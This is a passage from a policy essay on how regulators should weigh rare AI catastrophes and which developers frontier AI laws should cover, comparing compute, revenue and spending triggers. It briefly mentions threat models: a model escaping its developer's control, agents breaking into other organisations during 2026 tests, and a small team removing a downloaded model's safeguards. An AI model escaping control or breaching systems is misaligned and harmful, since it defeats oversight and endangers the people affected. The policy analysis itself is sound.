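which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's roughly nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1%. Shulman and Thornley put that at about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley's general conclusion doesn't depend much on AI. If the AI risk were zero, their calculation would still give about 0.45%, more than four times the risk from cars. But this doesn't help an AI regulator, who needs Ord's 10% estimate of the AI risk. Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then destroy humanity's long-term potential, both largely his own judgement. Shulman and Thornley reply that a measure is often worthwhile as long as the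 estimates exceed some low value.

A cost-benefit test also needs an estimate of how far a measure would reduce the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, value each expected death prevented at about $9 million. If a licensing scheme for AI models cut each American's risk of dying over ten years by 1 in 10,000, it would prevent 33,000 expected deaths in a population of 330 million and be worth about $300 billion. If it cut the risk by 1 in 100 million, it would be worth about $30 million. It would be very hard to find evidence to distinguish these two effects.

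A large enough harm can outweigh everything else, however improbable it is. Posner discussed the suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the Earth into a dense sphere. The chance was extremely small, but multiplying it by the value of everyone's life might still seem to justify a ban. By this reasoning, anyone could stop a project by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

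It's hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would probably accept another tiny loss of probability for another huge gain in lives, and another after that. After enough trades, they would be left with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of lives, even though each trade looked like an improvement.

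Phillips-Robins thinks that extravagant claims usually deserve less initial belief. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. On some statistical models, an official who starts from ordinary experience should assign a policy a lower expected value as its claimed benefit grows. Phillips-Robins therefore recommends that agencies back any calculation based on tiny probabilities and enormous harms with a plausible argument in words. This works well for strangelets, which few physicists feared, but is less decisive for AI, because experts disagree about whether the argument is plausible.

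### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Averages are also less reliable when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Human height follows a bell curve, so extremes are very rare. About 95% of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and the tallest person on record was 8 ft 11. Share prices have "fat tails", meaning that extremes are much more common than on a bell curve. Phillips-Robins reports that the largest monthly rise in the main US share index from 1871 to 2021 was about 50%, whereas the expected largest rise on a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16%. Pandemic deaths also have fat tails.

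Suppose that accidents which kill 10 or more people happen once a year on average, those which kill 100 or more happen once in ten years, and so on, with each tenfold increase in deaths ten times as rare. This is the slope of −1 on the F-N curve. Accidents that kill N or more people then happen 10/N times a year, and each tenfold range of sizes adds the same number of expected deaths:

10 × ln 10 ≈ 23 per year.

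There are about nine such tenfold ranges between 10 deaths and the world's population of 8 billion, so the total is about 205 expected deaths a year. An accident that kills 400 or more happens once in forty years, so a regulator with forty years of records would typically have seen only smaller accidents, which account for less than a fifth of the expected deaths.

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this kind of reasoning to climate change. Phillips-Robins explains it with an official estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide has a 90% chance of warming the planet by two to five degrees, which implies a 5% chance of more than five. Both a bell curve and a curve with a fat tail fit that estimate. Warming above about six degrees is very unlikely under the bell curve, but the fat-tailed curve puts the chance of more than ten degrees above 1%.

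Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that a decision-maker who is uncertain how likely extreme outcomes are should assign them a higher probability because of that uncertainty. Even if these outcomes are very rare, a decision-maker who doesn't know how rare has to allow for the possibility that they are more common. More data reduces the uncertainty only slowly, because rare events provide few observations.

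Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" assumes that the risk has a fat tail, that people are averse to risk, and that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Suppose that welfare is −1/c, where c is the share of today's consumption that people have left. A fall to a tenth lowers welfare by 9 units, a fall to a hundredth by 99, and a fall to a thousandth by 999. If the probabilities of these outcomes are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, each adds about 0.01 to the expected loss. If the pattern continues forever, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up nearly everything it has to avoid the risk.

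Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that this result holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. In the example, if each worse outcome were a hundred times rarer than the last instead of ten times, the series would add up to only about 0.01. Real losses are also limited, since extinction is the worst that can happen to humanity and people accept small risks of death every day for the sake of other things. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the loss at extinction, but Phillips-Robins points out that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

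Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities, and the basic ideas are enough for a regulator. Decades without a disaster are weak evidence about how likely the largest disasters are, and estimates of expected harm depend most on the events with the fewest observations. Neither point justifies unlimited spending on a danger just because someone can imagine it.

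### Precaution and minimum probabilities

Some people would ignore the probabilities and act on severity alone. The precautionary principle, which is more popular in Europe than in the United States, holds that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction against a possible danger. Under a strict version called maximin, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Phillips-Robins tests maximin on a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the clinical trials missed a problem that could harm millions. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so the regulator would have to reject the drug even if that chance were a thousand times smaller. Maximin can also fail to give an answer. A regulator worried about epidemics could fund vaccines, laboratory safety or disease monitoring, but a terrible epidemic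 would remain possible whichever it chose.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle can't guide a choice between options that are both dangerous. A ban on a powerful AI model might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent the discovery of a cure for a serious disease. According to *Uncertainty* (Farber 2012), Sunstein also thinks the principle often seems to offer guidance only because people neglect probabilities. Still, he treats catastrophes as a special case and has proposed several precautionary rules for them, some stricter than others.

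Farber's own rule takes account of the best case as well as the worst. Officials choose a number α between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic they want to be, and then calculate

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case.

When α is 1, this rule is the same as maximin. For the epidemic, the worst case is 10,000 expected deaths a year and the best is 1. Their weighted average exceeds the 200 deaths from medical advice whenever α is above about 0.02, so an official would have to be extremely optimistic to put medical advice first.

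Farber likes this rule because politicians and the public can understand and debate the choice of α. But officials must still decide which worst case is plausible enough to include, which requires a judgement about probability. If they included a third expert's estimate that the epidemic had a 1 in 10 chance, the α needed to rank it first would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Because the rule also gives weight to benefits, Farber finds that it suggests more caution about climate change than about nanotechnology. It could favour leniency about releasing an AI model if the model's best case were good enough.

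At the other extreme, a regulator can ignore any risk whose probability is below some minimum. HSE comes close to this when it leaves broadly acceptable risks alone. A minimum keeps an office from spending the year on far-fetched dangers, but if the minimum is based only on probability, the office treats a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of one death the same as an equal chance of a billion deaths. Applying the minimum also requires a credible estimate of the probability, as HSE's lower boundary does. If officials set it at 1 in 100,000, whether the epidemic made the agenda would depend on which expert's estimate they used.

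### Why agencies neglect rare disasters

An agency will probably give rare disasters too little attention, whatever method it adopts. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to take too much, and together they ruin it. Communities can learn from such losses and agree on limits. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, contrasts the tragedy of the commons with the way people misperceive and mismanage catastrophes that are both rare and global.

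Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the best reason to act early against a rare catastrophe is that nobody can learn from experience of one, rather than that its probability is uncertain. By this standard, loss of control warrants early action more than AI-assisted fraud does, even if both are uncertain. Wiener also observes that experts tend to worry about these rare risks more than the public does, although the public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers. He doesn't conclude that regulators should ban whatever experts fear, because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

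Phillips-Robins collects other explanations for neglect. Psychologists find that people tend to ignore small probabilities and events they have never experienced. Economists point out that a country that pays to prevent a pandemic also protects countries that pay nothing, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. Voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster. All three probably play a part, and any of them could lead even diligent, competent officials to neglect a risk.

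Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to go further and count a small, uncertain risk of disaster as zero. In 1983, for example, the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction to its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the Court relied partly on the Commission's conservative estimates and its disclosure of the scientific uncertainty. It held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

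The ruling does not let regulators simply ignore possible disasters, because the Commission had considered the uncertainty before it rounded down. Courts could give the same deference to an agency that chose to take a small risk seriously. Farber gives a worse example, in which the Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it couldn't quantify the risk. Britain's ONR also lacks the numbers, but it assesses the danger in words.

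An agency that takes rare disasters seriously will also raise many false alarms. Viscusi and Zeckhauser consider an island whose residents are told to evacuate whenever a disastrous hurricane is 5% likely. Each evacuation seems prudent, but residents would leave unnecessarily an average of 19 times before the disaster came. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser say ten, which seems to be a slip.) After several false alarms, some people would stop leaving. An AI regulator that delayed every model with a 5% chance of serious danger would have the same problem, and regaining trust would be harder because nobody could see the disaster that its delay had prevented.

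### Are AI risk probabilities good enough to use?

People disagree most about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of this probability. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

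Most risk estimates come from past events of a similar kind. Car insurers can use millions of past accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing about whether anyone will build such a system, or lose control of it, from proposed comparisons such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a minute chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

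A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers do this for large asteroid impacts, since they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor examine a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the estimates of sceptical and concerned groups differed by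 a factor of 250.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group cited by Lohn | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Bates | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | 1.6% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
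| Concerned group cited by Lohn | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 25% |

The spread among forecasts would matter less if regulators could tell from past accuracy whom to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they can't. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, a common scoring method would need around 100 million forecasts to identify the better one reliably. This figure exaggerates the difficulty, because on the same assumptions roughly 100,000 would be enough if both answered the same questions, and about 1,000 if all those questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%. But a forecaster who did well on 1,000 rare events might still have no special skill at predicting extinction by AI, so the lack of comparable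 events is the more serious objection to relying on past accuracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people burdened by them. They doubt that a number the forecasters themselves can't explain could justify a ban on publishing AI models, for example.

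Perhaps the best reply comes from Phillips-Robins, who argues that a policymaker can't avoid the bet. Someone at a crossing who refuses to estimate the traffic still has to walk or wait. Similarly, a regulator that does nothing is acting as though the risk were too small to justify acting. Suppose a measure against the epidemic would halve its probability but use resources that could save 100 people a year elsewhere. The measure would save 500,000 × p lives a year, so a regulator that wants to save as many people as possible and rejects the measure is acting as though p were below 1 in 5,000.

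This reply refutes the view that inaction is neutral. It doesn't show that the regulator knows p, because rejecting the measure is consistent with any probability from zero to 1 in 5,000. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, observed that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should improve their estimates rather than abandon them, which is good advice when they have evidence to do so.

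*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends numerical estimates on other grounds. People interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in widely different ways, so numbers make disagreements clearer. Forecasters can also revise them as events unfold. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman works for Metaculus, and a single success is weak evidence about forecasts in general. The question also resolved within three months, during which forecasters could follow a great deal of news. Hickman's stronger claim is the more modest one that these exercises help policymakers mainly by identifying the warning signs of a catastrophe, and that the exact probabilities matter less.

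Lohn proposes that officials ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one side is certain to have a star, and up to four could have one. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, "belief" and the upper figure, 4/6, "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

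An expert who gives AI extinction a 25% probability could mean that a quarter of the evidence points to it and three quarters points against it. She could also mean that there is 0.1% support for it, 0.3% against it, and 99.6% ignorance. A regulator might restrict development in the first case and fund research in the second. Lohn shows that the two groups whose estimates differed by a factor of 250 could agree exactly on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, and differ only on the strength of the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

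The method is good at locating a disagreement but no better than other methods at settling it. For example, Lohn combines the views of two experts, who assign 15% and 20% of their belief to a catastrophe and the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a plausibility of 4%, and another gives 32%. Choosing between these rules raises much the same difficulty as choosing between arithmetic and geometric means, and Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming.

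For extinction, though, the spread of estimates may not change the ranking. The sceptical group's 0.1% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 75,000 per year, or more than 100,000 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people. That is far above most harms that an AI regulator deals with, so a regulator that accepts both expected value and the sceptics' own number would put extinction near the top of its list. It can avoid that conclusion only by rejecting the number, rejecting expected value for such cases, or showing that it could do little to reduce the risk. If its work could cut the risk by only one part in 10,000, it would save about 11 expected lives a year, and a programme that saved 100 people from bad medical advice would be better. People debating the probabilities have given much less attention to how far a regulator could reduce the risk, although a regulator has a better chance of answering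 that question.

### Deciding without an agreed number

A regulator can choose measures that are worthwhile whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such policies, and want them to help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Requiring developers to protect their models from theft, for instance, helps against ordinary criminals as well as in a catastrophe. The main objection is that this test favours people who think the risk is low, because it excludes any costly measure that is useful only in a catastrophe, such as an emergency stockpile of vaccines. It would be fairer to also consider how badly a set of policies would perform if the risk were high.

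The regulator can also pay for better information. Suppose that it has to choose between a programme that halves the deaths from medical advice and one that halves the probability of the epidemic. If it gives the pessimistic expert a 2% chance of being right, each programme saves about 100 people a year on average. A study that revealed which expert was right would let it choose the better programme every time, and save

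0.02 × 5,000 + 0.98 × 100 = 198

people a year on average. If it gave each expert an even chance, the epidemic programme alone would save 2,500, and the study would raise this only to 2,550. In relative terms, then, information is worth most to a regulator that is close to undecided.

No available study could determine whether the yearly chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000, and the danger may grow while officials wait for results. Researchers can more realistically test one step, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but even that proved difficult in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

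Another approach is to keep decisions reversible. A developer can offer a new model to a few hundred users first and withdraw it if a serious danger emerges. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. A regulator could therefore demand more evidence before an irreversible step than before a reversible one. But waiting can also do permanent harm. If a model would help doctors save 10,000 people a year, a six-month delay would lead to 5,000 deaths. The argument for reversibility is strongest when a limited release would provide most of the benefits.

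Finally, a regulator can reserve a fixed share of its effort for extreme risks, so that frequent complaints don't take up all its time. It wouldn't need to agree on a probability first, and inventing a more frightening disaster wouldn't increase the share. The objection is that the share is arbitrary. An office that reserves a fifth of its time can't show with evidence that a tenth or a half would be worse. It may also keep doing the same work after the danger has changed. It could review the share each year and publish its reasons, but if it cut the share whenever other work became urgent, frequent harms would again take up the time meant for rare ones.

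## Which AI developers should be singled out for closer regulation?

A regulator can address extreme risks only at companies the law covers. Frontier AI laws define which companies are covered with a trigger, a measurable condition such as the size of a training run or a company's yearly sales. A badly chosen trigger can miss a developer whose models are dangerous, or cover so many harmless developers that officials have little time for the dangerous ones. Moving the threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other, so what the law measures may matter more than the exact number.

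### The triggers in current laws and bills

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI laws with nearly identical coverage rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the laws apply to developers that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company is based.

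Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers into tiers by spending as well as revenue. An earlier draft by the same sponsors used the states' $500 million revenue line, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same week, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. It measures compute by its price, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Anthropic has also been showing members of Congress its own draft bill.

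| Law or proposal | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Enacted; duty to publish a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028 |
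| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP. "Large": over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Before the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing worth over $100 million at US cloud prices, and at least $500 million annual revenue from the system | Introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, and either over $500 million annual AI revenue or over $1 billion annual AI research spending | Private draft |

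The date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The federal rows could change soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan may pursue a new version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. The original bill would have overridden the state laws on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), although she had not published the full text by the end of November. For now, only the states' triggers bind developers in the United States.

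### Anthropic's draft bill

The coverage figures for Anthropic's draft come from a policy framework that the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would let the government halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to order one.

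Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. This slightly overstates the problem, because the condition limits orders to block a model, and the developer would still have to test it and report serious incidents. But "imminent" is a demanding standard, and an official with good evidence that a model would help someone build a weapon within two years might not satisfy a judge.

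Anthropic has an interest in the bill's wording because the bill would regulate it. The company also has recent experience of a government suspension. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic stopped access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The draft would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model and override some state laws. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

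A company's interest in a proposal doesn't make it a bad one. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and says Anthropic has done more than other frontier laboratories, but he considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without first asking a judge, based on a written finding that the developer could then challenge.

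### Training compute

Training compute is an attractive trigger for closer regulation because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But the figure of 10^26 FLOP has little scientific basis. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines its use in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and finds nothing in machine learning research to suggest that models become especially dangerous at that threshold. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

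The threshold will also become less selective as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Fewer than 200 companies would be covered, since one company can train several models, but many of the models would no longer be at the frontier. This will happen sooner with the EU's lower threshold.

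The errors in the other direction are probably more serious. One source of them is computation spent when somebody uses a model. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to work through a problem before answering, and it performs better when it has more time to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that could be wrong. By the rule of thumb of 6 × N × D, a model of that size would need

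10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14

tokens of training data, or about 170 trillion, to reach the US threshold. That is many times more than developers were using at the time. A user can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and no compute threshold in the table counts that.

The states have fixed part of this problem. California's definition, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that such later training takes 10–20% of total training compute and is growing. The definition doesn't clearly answer other questions they raise, such as how to count compute when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another or restarts a failed run from an earlier point. If two states counted that compute differently, the same model could be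 a frontier model in only one of them.

Distillation makes the question of generated data pressing. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, often by using the large model's answers as training data. Suppose that the large model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the small one has 100 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes

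6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 1% of the large model's total and below both the US and EU thresholds. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may keep the ability that worries a regulator. The original text of New York's bill, from the New York State Senate, expressly covered models distilled from a frontier model. New York has since overhauled the law.

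Better training methods have a similar effect. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in a lecture that the company's reasoning approach was comparable to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That is one employee's comparison and probably overstates the gain, but much slower progress would still make a fixed threshold ineffective. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halves every year. After one year, a developer could reach it with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and stay outside the state laws. After four years, it would take 10^25 FLOP, which does not exceed even the EU's threshold.

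Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, create a different gap in regulation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that these models lag behind the frontier by about four months. This average doesn't show how soon a particular dangerous ability will spread, but it suggests that closer regulation of the leading closed models provides a short period of protection. Some open-weight developers train with enough compute to fall under the state laws, though a state would struggle to enforce those laws against a company in China.

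The people who modify the models are even harder to regulate. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A small team that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 10^22 FLOP to remove its safeguards doesn't seem to qualify, and the original developer may have complied with every duty.

### Revenue and spending

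Revenue is easy to audit, and it roughly indicates how widely people use a company's products and how much the company can afford to spend on compliance. It is a poor measure of what a model can do. On its own, a revenue threshold would cover every large bank and supermarket chain that trained a modest model. The states largely avoid this by covering only developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but large errors are still possible. A conglomerate with one unremarkable model just above the compute threshold is subject to the full set of duties, while a well-funded laboratory with a far better model and $100 million in sales is not.

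Revenue also lags behind capability. The Illinois law applies its $500 million threshold to revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, when its most important model might be a year old.

Spending is a better measure for laboratories that invest heavily before they sell anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending lets a regulator start work before a training run ends. Anthropic's framework uses a similar figure but lets a developer qualify through revenue instead.

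The period over which spending is counted makes a large difference to which developers qualify. The FRONTIER Act sets its spending threshold at $1 billion over 36 months. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year would reach that threshold by its third year but would never reach one of $1 billion in a single year. The Act also requires more than $50 million in revenue over the same 36 months, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would avoid the large tier's framework and audit duties. It would still have to publish reports on models it released and notify the government of serious incidents.

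A test based on spending misses developers that build capable models with little money, for example by distillation. It also rewards companies for classifying research as something else in their accounts. A price-based threshold, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's, rises in FLOP as computing prices fall. Suppose that $1 buys 10^18 operations from a cloud provider, so that $100 million buys 10^26. If prices halve, the same sum buys 2 × 10^26, and the threshold doubles. This stops the law from gradually covering ordinary models, but it also raises the threshold at a time when better methods may call for a lower one.

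The AI Kill Switch Act is also limited to systems that a company offers to outside users. It would not cover a model that a laboratory used only for its own research, although such a model could escape its controls too.

### Capability

Regulators want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, so the most direct trigger would be the capability itself. But somebody has to test for the capability before anyone knows whether the law applies. A regulator needs access to the model to do that, and it usually gets access through that same law. The developer could run the tests itself, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would then have a reason not to look for dangerous properties, or not to disclose them. They add that such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

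These objections are strong when capability is the only trigger, but weaker when it is used to add developers that other triggers miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators draft the rule cautiously. The EU already allows something similar, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold.

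Officials can also download and test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and these are the models for which training compute is the least reliable guide. But by the time officials find a dangerous capability in a published model, other people already have copies, and designation can only affect what the developer does next.

### One developer under every trigger

Suppose a laboratory called Larkfield trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on answers from a rival's larger model, and offers the model in Europe and the United States. Larkfield has annual revenue of $80 million and spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research. The following year it trains a second model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while its revenue and spending stay the same. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the two training runs would cost $50 million and $200 million.

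| Trigger | After the first model | After the second model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Covered, without the duties of a large developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered as a large developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered | Not covered, because revenue is too low |
| Anthropic's draft | Depends on what counts as a very large model | Probably covered |
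| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Covered | Covered |

After the first model, Larkfield meets the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests for a large developer, but the bill doesn't apply to the company at all because it doesn't meet the compute condition. After the second model, the states require relatively little of Larkfield because it has few customers, although the model might be as capable as one from a company fifty times its size.

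Now suppose Larkfield's engineers find a way to match the second model with a quarter of the compute and train that version instead. The total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP again. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act no longer apply, although the model is just as capable of causing harm. The sample rule from Ball and Ramakrishnan still covers Larkfield, because the discovery didn't reduce its research budget. If Larkfield then publishes the weights and ten volunteers fine-tune them, neither that rule nor any US trigger in the table covers the volunteers.

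### Regulating the company instead of the model

Entity-based regulation is triggered by characteristics of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for it, in a paper written before Dean Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. They argue that regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because developers constantly change their models and the systems around them.

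They also argue that some of the most serious risks don't come from the properties of any single model. A developer might fail to guard a new training method that a foreign government wants to steal, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might connect a highly autonomous model that has no knowledge of pathogens to a weaker model that has such knowledge. A rule about each model's properties would miss all of these risks. The incidents of 2026, in which developers' agents broke into other organisations during tests, support the argument because much of what went wrong was in how the companies ran the tests.

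Entity-based rules are also easier to administer. If the law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide when a fine-tuned or recombined model counts as new. Under an entity-based rule, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on the capabilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between. The regulator would also have fewer files to manage. If eight companies train 25 models each, it would have eight files, one per company, instead of 200.

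Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish the trigger that brings a company under a law from the duties the law then imposes. A law could use a model's training compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulate all their risky activities. The state laws partly do this. In California, a training run brings a large developer under the law, but the framework it must publish for managing catastrophic risk concerns the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this approach as a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the weaknesses of the compute trigger.

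The risk that companies will split their research among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold seems manageable. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already combine the figures of affiliates under common control, and banking and labour law have long used similar tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms that develop frontier systems, so an attempt by one of them to hide a billion dollars of research would be conspicuous.

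The objection that a big company isn't necessarily a dangerous one is harder to answer. A spending threshold assumes that danger is concentrated among the developers who spend the most. This is plausible for new dangers, which will probably appear first in the most expensive models, but it becomes less plausible as each danger gets cheaper to reproduce.

### Incumbents and small developers

Critics object to these triggers for opposite reasons. Some think the triggers protect the largest companies from competition. *Amuse on X's National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, notes that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the FRONTIER Act and warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could have the same effect as a ban. A new laboratory might run out of money while it waits to be assessed.

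The sponsors respond that small developers fall outside the heavier tiers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to research spending lets the bill focus on a handful of companies and leave startups alone. The tiers do weaken the charge that the bill would entrench incumbents. Only very large developers would need a licensed assessor, so a shortage of assessors would affect the incumbents first, as the newsletter partly concedes.

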